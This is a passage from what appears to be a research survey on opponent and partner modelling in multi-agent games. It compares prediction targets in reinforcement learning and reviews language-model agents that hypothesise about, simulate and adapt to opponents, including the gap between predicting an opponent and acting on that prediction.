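MIX might owe its lead to the extra training signal or the larger network. To check, the researchers added the four prediction losses to the agent with no model, and separately trained one large recurrent encoder on all four targets. Both versions did worse than MIX in foraging and football. In predator-prey, both beat the agent with no model when distant predators were hidden, but not when all predators were always visible, probably because they gained mainly by working out where the predators were. MIX kept its lead in both conditions. It also stayed ahead in one test where the rivals had larger encoders and another where its own were smaller.

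The experiments don't include an agent with memory that learns only from reward. The agent with no model acts on its latest observation alone, while all of MIX's encoders have memory, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of the prediction targets from the effect of memory.

An agent with no prediction target can still learn a lot about its partner. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to play Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The networks could choose which task the partner worked on, and they tended to give each partner the task it did faster. A linear probe could recover the partner's speeds from the network's memory.

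The probe recovered much less when the network couldn't choose the partner's task. In a separate experiment where agents couldn't see their partners at all, those with memory averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 1.08 for those without. When an agent trained with a prediction target is compared with a memoryless agent, gains attributed to the target may therefore come from memory alone.

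### Predicting destinations under fog

Petran and Edelkamp studied one prediction target, the opponent's destination, under varied conditions. Their transformer reads up to 50 of the agent's past observations and gives each grid cell a probability of being that destination. They labelled the destination in hindsight as the location of the next food the opponent ate, or as the opponent's final position if it ate no more.

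The labels also give some weight to cells near the destination, so that near misses are penalised less than distant guesses. The weight is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the destination. At the start of training σ² is 2, and a neighbouring cell gets 78 per cent of the destination's weight. Later σ² is 0.5, and it gets 37 per cent.

The agent's Q-network receives these probabilities as an extra map layer, a heatmap of likely destinations. The researchers had to pretrain the transformer on games between scripted players. Without pretraining, the early heatmaps were noise, and the Q-network learned to ignore them and didn't recover.

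The experiments use a sparse map, with seven pieces of food scattered behind walls, and a dense one, with five pieces in the centre. Agents see two cells in thick fog and five in thin fog. The learner trains against a scripted opponent that heads for the nearest food, unless it estimates that the learner is closer. The tests add an opponent that picks food at random, and a tracker that sees through the fog and heads for the food nearest the learner.

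The table shows how many more pieces per game the agent collected on the sparse map than a similar Q-network without the heatmap. An equal share on this map is 3.5 pieces. For the last column, the researchers replaced the heatmap with zeros after training.

| Opponent | Fog | Gain with heatmap | Gain with heatmap blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest food (used in training) | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
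| Nearest food (used in training) | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random food | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random food | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The heatmap gave little or no advantage against the tracker. Predicting a tracker's destination gives the learner less new information than predicting a forager's, because a tracker's destination depends mainly on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows. On the dense map, the gain was at most 0.23 pieces of food whenever the ordinary Q-network trained successfully. Losing a race for food matters little there because more is close by.

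Knowing the opponent's probable position can partly replace knowing its destination. When agents also kept a belief map of where the food and the opponent probably were, the gain against the training opponent fell from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog and from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog, averaged over two training methods. Part of the fall in thin fog happened because the agent with the heatmap did worse when it also had the belief map.

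### Steadier training or better information

A prediction can give the agent information to act on during play, or it can improve what the network learns during training. If the designer removes the prediction after training, only the training benefit should remain.

The agents in the table learned from three real rewards at a time before using an estimate, which made training fairly reliable. The trained policy clearly relied on the heatmap, since blanking it removed the whole gain in five of the six cases. Against the training opponent in thick fog, blanking it reduced the agent's average from 3.33 pieces to 2.23.

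The pattern changed when agents used the one-step update of ordinary Q-learning. Food is rare, so its reward spreads back through the Q-values slowly, and the ordinary Q-network often trained badly. In thin fog, all three of its training runs ended with less than half of an equal share of the food. The agent with the heatmap never collapsed. It gained 1.50 pieces against the training opponent, and 0.84 of that gain remained when the heatmap was blanked. Against the tracker in thick fog, it gained 0.52 pieces with or without the heatmap. Here the model mostly made training steadier.

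The blanking test may exaggerate the value of the information because a blank heatmap, like the vector of zeros that Grover and colleagues gave their wrestlers, never appeared in training. A real heatmap from a different game would be a fairer replacement. The heatmap also summarises 50 past observations that the ordinary Q-network never receives, so Petran and Edelkamp can't separate the value of predicting destinations from the value of having a history.

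Their evidence is also thin in places. Each setting had only three training runs, and they left out one baseline run that had collapsed. The gain of 0.31 against the random opponent has a standard deviation of 0.31. The grids are small, with fixed starting positions and food, and all the opponents follow scripts. The study includes no rival modelling method, so its results support predicting destinations over having no model, but don't show that destinations are a better target than actions.

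The benefit of prediction for training is easier to isolate when agents never use their predictions in play. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, trained teams of agents that exchange messages. During training, each agent also predicted its teammates' movements and future rewards. Before testing, the researchers discarded the network that made these predictions.

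| Predicted during training | Predator-prey: steps to finish | Football: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Movements and rewards | 22.2 | 83.6% |
| Movements only | 24.5 | 73.0% |
| Rewards only | 36.9 | 19.1% |
| Neither | 39.4 | 8.4% |

Predicting movements helped far more than predicting rewards, although accuracy at predicting rewards correlated more strongly with performance (0.55, compared with 0.41 for movements). The researchers explain that the learning algorithm already trains each agent to estimate its own future reward, so a similar second task adds little. The correlation between prediction accuracy and performance is therefore a poor guide to which target to train on.

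This seems to conflict with MIX, whose reward target did best in predator-prey. But in MIX the agent is the prey and faces three opponents, while here the agents are predators hunting a stationary prey together. MIX also uses the contrastive loss, predicts only a few steps ahead and passes the embedding to the policy. The movement predictions in predator-prey included the prey's location, so some of their benefit may come from learning about the map.

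### When prediction adds nothing or does harm

*JaxAHT* (2026) compared LIAM and MeLIBA with a standard reinforcement learner, giving all three the same amount of experience. The researchers tried up to 140 settings for each method on most tasks, chose the best using one group of partners and tested it with another.

LIAM, MeLIBA and the standard learner scored about the same in two cooperative foraging tasks. In a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, LIAM and MeLIBA scored much lower than the standard learner. In Overcooked, MeLIBA scored well above the other two, and LIAM scored higher than the standard learner in one of the two kitchens.

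The researchers attribute this to the roles partners take on in Overcooked. If an agent's partner fetches onions, the agent should deliver dishes, and vice versa, so the best response changes sharply from one partner to another. In the other games, a network may learn what it needs about its partner from reward alone, and a prediction loss could then interfere with learning to earn reward. Such interference can't be the whole explanation for the original LIAM, because its prediction loss trains the encoder and not the policy.

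Better information about a partner helps little if the agent hasn't learned to use it. The networks in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* learned from games with 80 trained partners and then played Overcooked with scripted ones. In the hardest kitchen, adding the partner's true previous action as an input raised one method's average return from −7.9 to −3.6 and another's from −15.9 to −11.8, but both still did worse than acting at random, which scored 0. In two other kitchens, the effect was small and inconsistent. Returns stayed flat over 100 episodes with the same partner, and adding a loss for predicting the next observation didn't fix this. In some of the easier kitchens, the most capable partner did nearly all the work, so even a perfect model of that partner couldn't have raised the score much.

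*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) also reports that training agents to predict other players' data, such as their positions and inventories, didn't help them learn and made the agents worse in almost all cases.

Language models that don't train on the task show only the play-time effect. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of them on 1,000 household tasks in a simulator, with one acting as a robot and the other as a person. It separately switched on three abilities: seeing what the partner was doing, sharing knowledge of objects when in the same room, and predicting the partner's next action before choosing one's own.

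Seeing the partner reduced unnecessary work for all four models. For DeepSeek V3.2, it fell from 38 to 28 per cent of actions. Sharing knowledge of objects shortened the tasks by up to a quarter. But predicting the partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 percentage points. The agents may have left jobs undone because they expected the partner to do them. The predictions were often wrong, and some of the correct ones only named what the partner was already doing. When the researchers counted only the next action as correct, accuracy on the type of action fell by more than a third. Each configuration ran only once, but a drop in 15 of 16 comparisons is unlikely to be due to chance.

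### What a fair comparison needs

These studies suggest several requirements for testing a prediction target:

1. The agent with no model should have the same memory and see the same history as the agent with one.
2. Agents with different targets should have networks of similar size, the same amount of experience and equal tuning. Scores in *JaxAHT* varied widely with the settings. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tuned the shared learning algorithm on the agent with no model, and they warn that tuning it separately for each method could change the margins.
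3. Test opponents should be absent from all training data, including the model's. Petran and Edelkamp's random-food opponent was new to the Q-network but not to the transformer that predicted its destination.
4. The researchers should estimate how much a perfect model could gain, for example by training a best response to each opponent. This estimate can be too low. In *JaxAHT*, agents trained with many partners sometimes beat the supposed best response to one of them.
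5. A test during play should replace the prediction with a realistic wrong one, to show whether the policy uses it.

None of the studies meets all five criteria. MIX's experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the prediction target. *JaxAHT* has the most careful tuning but compares only two modelling methods.

### Which target suits which game

Predicting the opponent's observation works well when that observation contains hidden information that decides the outcome, such as a card. Predicting the agent's own future reward suits games like predator-prey, where the outcome depends on what several others do together. Touching one predator is good but touching two is bad, so the future reward reflects how all three predators' movements together affect the agent.

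Predicting movements and next actions worked well in both football experiments, although one involved opponents and the other teammates. Predicting future states gave mixed results. It worked well as the only target in Kuhn poker, and OMG, which predicts future states, performed about as well as MIX in foraging when the opponents were not too diverse. OMG did much worse when the predators were hidden, and in football, where each observation contains 115 numbers.

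Predicting an opponent's destination helps most when the opponent wants things that are scattered around the map, chooses them for its own reasons and is often out of sight. Destination prediction is the closest these experiments come to testing the inference of motives. In Self Other-Modeling, inferring goals also worked better than predicting actions, but the designers supplied the list of goals. None of these studies compares goal prediction with action prediction after the layout changes, when predicting goals should have the largest advantage.

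The evidence on foraging is mixed. MIX and OMG did well in a version where players partly compete, but against an agent without memory. LIAM and MeLIBA gained nothing in the cooperative versions, where every method was carefully tuned. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

Before choosing what to predict, a designer can check whether modelling the opponent could help at all in a given game. The designer trains a best response to each of several opponents, then plays every response against every opponent. If each response does well only against the opponent it was trained against, the agent has a reason to find out which opponent it faces. If one response does nearly as well as the best response against every opponent, the agent can play that one without an opponent model.

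## Language-model agents that describe their opponents

A language model can write its model of an opponent in ordinary words, such as "this player always takes the nearest food". The designer doesn't have to list types or goals beforehand, because the language model can suggest hypotheses based on its training text. One sentence can also combine a habit with a motive, as in "she defects because I defected first". The agents in the next three subsections keep the language model's weights fixed and change only its context, the text it receives before each answer.

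### Scoring hypotheses against play

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an early agent of this kind on GPT-4. One of their test games turns rock-paper-scissors into a game on a map. Players collect resources that stand for the three moves, and when one player zaps the other, what they are carrying decides who wins. The agent doesn't know its opponent's strategy. It works as follows:

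1. The language model reads the record of past encounters, along with the best earlier hypotheses, and writes a new hypothesis about the opponent's strategy.
2. It uses the new hypothesis and up to five earlier ones to make separate predictions of what the opponent will carry next.
3. After the encounter, each hypothesis gets a score r of 1 if its prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent then updates the hypothesis's value, V ← V + 0.3(r − V).
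4. Once a value reaches 0.7, the agent treats that hypothesis as validated and relies on it until the value drops below 0.7. If no hypothesis is validated, it uses the newest.
5. The language model turns the chosen hypothesis into a plan, such as collecting paper, and then into smaller steps. An ordinary pathfinding program moves the agent.

A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to pass the threshold, with its value rising to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. One wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23, and even a value of 1 would fall to 0.4. These large drops help the agent notice when an opponent switches strategy, but an opponent that makes occasional mistakes will repeatedly push a correct hypothesis below the threshold. Bayesian updating over types handles such mistakes better if each type's model includes some chance of error.

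In this game, the hypotheses describe opponent types, since each gives the opponent's strategy for the whole match. The method also allows hypotheses about goals or competence, but it scores them only by the behaviour they predict, so it can't distinguish motives that lead to the same behaviour.

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios across four games, for five episodes each. It earned more than every baseline in all nine scenarios of the two-player game above and in all the cooking scenarios. In the prisoner's dilemma, a trained reinforcement learner earned more than the agent overall, possibly because the learner collected resources more efficiently.

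The agent's rewards were near zero or negative while it searched for a hypothesis and consistently high after it validated one. By then it had also seen more of its opponent, so the timing alone doesn't show that the hypothesis helped. Removing parts of the method gives better evidence. Without scoring, GPT-4 found the right hypothesis inconsistently, and the agent received lower rewards. Keeping old hypotheses helped most against an opponent that always played the best response to the agent's last move.

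*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hypothetical Minds used about 544,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per game of Liar's Dice, nearly all of them on past play. Chen and colleagues' own agent, also called SAGE, used about 11,000. It replaces the free-form hypothesis with probabilities for named types, such as "bluffer" and "honest", which it calculates from statistics of the opponent's play. The language model receives these probabilities and the move recommended by an equilibrium policy, then decides whether to deviate from that move. This structure addresses the inconsistency of free-form reasoning. In a small form of poker, Chen and colleagues found that a language model's estimate of the probability of the same opponent move could range from 10 to 90 per cent.

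| Average payoff per game | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel (a bidding game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 0.82 | 0.47 | 2.84 |
| SAGE | 1.14 | 0.49 | 2.74 |

This comparison favours SAGE because the opponents played named styles like those on SAGE's list. In direct matches against SAGE, Hypothetical Minds won by 1.65 per game in Leduc poker, drew in Liar's Dice and lost by 1.38 in Goofspiel.

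### Reconstructing the opponent's reasoning

*Structured Opponent Modeling* (SOM; Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the language model describe how an opponent's observations lead to its actions, using a causal graph. An arrow from one item to another in the graph means that the first influences the second.

In one of their games, each player chooses a number from 1 to 100, and the player closest to 80 per cent of the average wins. If the others are likely to average 50, an agent should choose about 40. But if the others expect this too, it should choose a lower number. The agent builds and uses its graph as follows:

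1. It starts with an arrow from everything it can observe to the opponent's action.
2. After each round, the language model writes an explanation of how the opponent might have arrived at its number.
3. A second call to the language model extracts the intermediate steps, such as "expects the average to fall", and adds them to the graph. If a step means the same as an existing one, the agent raises that step's count instead. It keeps only the steps with the highest counts.
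4. To predict the next number, the language model works through the graph in order, inferring each step from the ones that lead to it. It also sees similar examples from earlier play with this opponent.
5. If the prediction is right, the agent stores the reasoning behind it as new examples.

The method predicts an opponent's actions from beliefs the opponent might hold, without estimating a reward function. A prediction can be correct even when the inferred reasoning is wrong. For example, an opponent might choose 32 because it expects an average of 40, or because 32 won the last round. If the graph contains the wrong explanation but the predicted number is right, the agent will still store that explanation as a success.

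With GPT-4o as the language model, the agent won an average of 53 per cent of games across seven kinds of opponent. The best alternative, which prompts the model to reason recursively about the other players, won 45 per cent. In an auction game where players bid for water to stay alive, the agent survived an average of 7.8 rounds, and the same alternative survived 7.1. Cao and colleagues also tested the method in the number game by adding its parts one at a time.

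| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With a fixed graph | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 51% |
| With pruning | 26.9% | 54% |
| With stored examples | 25.3% | 61% |

Adding intermediate steps reduced the prediction error by only 3.3 points but raised the win rate by 32 points. Small improvements in prediction can matter a lot when only the closest number wins. The steps may also have helped the agent choose its own number, which the prediction error doesn't measure.

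Because the graph and examples are text, another language model can use them without training. Using ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 8B won 7 per cent of its games against one opponent. It won 31 per cent when given a graph and examples that GPT-4o had built from playing the same opponent. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows in the graph show dependencies inferred from observation, which nobody has verified against the opponent's real reasoning.

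### Simulating the rest of a negotiation

In *opponent simulation*, an agent tests possible moves against an imitation of its opponent. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, a buyer and a seller repeatedly negotiate over the same kind of item. The seller's cost is 43 and the buyer can pay up to 63, but neither knows the other's limit. At a price of 50, the seller gains 7 and the buyer gains 13.

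Before each message, the agent generates five strategies and writes a message and an offer for each. A language model then summarises the opponent's usual behaviour from the record of past negotiations and plays the opponent's part. The agent simulates the rest of the negotiation after each candidate message and sends the one with the highest simulated reward. When the opponent's response is uncertain, the model is prompted to assume one that favours the agent, which encourages the agent to try new offers.

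The method is a verbal form of fictitious play. It models the opponent's average behaviour, so its hypothesis is about actions, although the summary may mention motives. As in other simulations, errors add up. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the imitator's error is at most 0.05 on each of the opponent's four remaining turns, the simulated value of a plan can be wrong by up to 0.2.

The paper tested the method with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, as both buyer and seller in the price negotiation and as both first and second player in a resource-trading game. The method raised the average reward in all 12 cases, and in 11 of them its gain was the largest of any method tested, though some of the differences were small compared with their uncertainty. Putting the whole procedure into one long prompt worked less well and lowered the reward in three cases. The method also kept its advantage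 when the seller's cost changed before every negotiation, so the buyer wasn't just memorising a good price.

Without such help, language models may learn little from repeated play. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times with access to the full record, their rewards in the last five negotiations were mostly similar to those in the first five.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to it

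A language model can predict its partner's behaviour and still fail to act on the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others' behaviour literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to it functional theory of mind. They argue that most benchmarks test only literal theory of mind, on the assumption that a model that predicts well will also respond well. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between the two abilities a "knowing-doing gap".

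In the simplest test by Riemer and colleagues, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. The researchers asked for the model's moves and its predictions of the partner's moves in separate prompts. They calculated the model's regret, which is how far its score per round fell below that of the best possible play. Random play has a regret of 1. The last column shows what the model's regret would have been if it had always played the best response to its own predictions.

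| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Regret if it followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting method | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted its partner almost perfectly but played little better than at random. Better predictions wouldn't have closed the gap, since even the newer Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24 when Riemer and colleagues gave it the payoffs and its partner's next move. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, played well but predicted badly. It did not adapt well when its partner responded to DeepSeek-R1's previous move, and its regret in rock-paper-scissors rose to 0.91.

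In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested GPT-5.4, the newest model in these experiments, in a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. This is matching pennies, with the seeker winning when both players choose the same place. The opponents are programs, so the researchers know exactly what each one predicts the model will do. For example, a hiding program that predicts the seeker will go left tends to hide on the right.

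GPT-5.4's reports of what its opponents expected were less accurate than always answering 50 per cent. But when given the correct expectations, it chose the best action in 96.3 per cent of 54 decisions, up from 66.7 per cent when it relied on its own reports. It also chose better with correct expectations than with shuffled ones, so the content of the information mattered. In this game, GPT-5.4 was better at using a belief than at inferring one, whereas Llama 3 had trouble using even its partner's true next move. The games and prompts differ, so this doesn't show that newer models have overcome that difficulty.

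Asking a model to describe its opponent before acting doesn't always help. Xie and colleagues had models state the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. GPT-5.4 gained an average of 9.0 points per 50-round match as a hider against one of the more sophisticated programs. Its 1.7-point gain as a seeker could be due to chance. Qwen2.5 32B lost about 27 points as a seeker and 32 as a hider against a simpler program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones.

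Other results suggest that recent models can track opponents well. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) found that GPT-5 was more accurate than people at tracking how deeply its opponents reasoned. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fitted short programs to recorded play. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, and the programs suggest this was because they tracked more complex patterns in their opponents' moves. None of the fitted programs included a model of what the opponent might think about the player, so winning did not require modelling the opponent's reasoning.

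### Whether the stated account drives the moves

A model's explanation of its opponent may have little to do with how it chose its move. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested this in games with hidden information by asking for the model's belief in a separate prompt after the move, then checking whether the move was the best response to that belief. Agreement was 0.19 above chance for Qwen and 0.17 above for Mistral in situations where their moves depended on the state of the game. For OLMo, it was 0.04 below chance. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the belief caused the move, since the model could have derived both from the same record of play.

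In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained linear probes to extract beliefs about the opponent's strategy from the internal activity of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss just before each model chose a move. The probes' estimates were usually more accurate than the beliefs the models stated when asked. In about 95 per cent of the repeated two-action games, the best response to these estimates would have earned more than the models' own play.

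Sobotka and colleagues then changed the models' internal activity to represent a different opponent strategy. In the two-action games, the models' moves shifted in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Writing the belief about the opponent's strategy into the prompt changed the moves much more, but didn't reliably raise the models' payoff.

Reasoning models write a long text before they act, so researchers can follow how their beliefs develop. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play the prisoner's dilemma against five fixed types of opponent. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers asked it to name the type of opponent it was facing and the action it would take. Its belief about the opponent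 tended to change before its chosen action did. The belief typically settled between 29 and 88 per cent of the way through the text, depending on the opponent, while the action settled only near the end.

Against tit-for-tat, this reasoning made the model play worse. Its probability of cooperating, the best action, fell from 71 per cent at the start of the reasoning text to 35 per cent at the end. In 95 per cent of the rounds where it ended with the wrong type, it had identified tit-for-tat earlier and then switched to another type. It often ended with "always defects", because its own defections had made tit-for-tat defect too. The model's input covered only the last ten rounds, so if both players had defected in all of them, it had no evidence to distinguish the two types.

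The model could also choose a good action when it described its opponent wrongly. It identified a random opponent only 26 per cent of the time, but assigned an 87 per cent probability to defecting, the best action against that opponent.

The written reasoning may leave out concerns present inside the model. The researchers used a method that estimates which words a model's internal activity is preparing it to write. In 74 per cent of rounds, words about exploitation appeared in these estimates but not in the written reasoning. In one round, they appeared 605 tokens before the text first mentioned exploitation. The researchers didn't remove these internal signals to see whether the moves changed, so the signals may not have affected the moves.

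Moving written reasoning from one decision to another is a more direct test of whether it drives the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) did this in grid worlds, although the reasoning wasn't specifically about opponents. When a model was given the beginning of its reasoning from another decision and made to act, its action followed that text. Editing the model's internal activity had much less effect. The written reasoning can therefore drive the action, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the reasoning matters.

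In a test that comes closer to inferring motives, Sobotka and colleagues had models decide which of two opponents they faced when the opponents differed only in their payoffs. The probes and the models' own answers were less accurate than when the prompt described each opponent's strategy, and sometimes barely better than guessing. Yet the larger models chose the best response more often in this test. They may have responded directly to the record of moves without working out the opponent's payoffs. The prompts also differed in how much information they gave about the opponents' strategies, which could explain part of the result.

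None of these experiments changes only the stated motive. A researcher could do so by giving a negotiating agent the same record of play in two cases, explaining the seller's refusals in one by a need for quick cash and in the other by a concern for fair treatment. Sellers with these motives would probably respond differently to a low offer of immediate payment. If the agent makes the same offer in both cases, the stated motive probably isn't affecting its decision.
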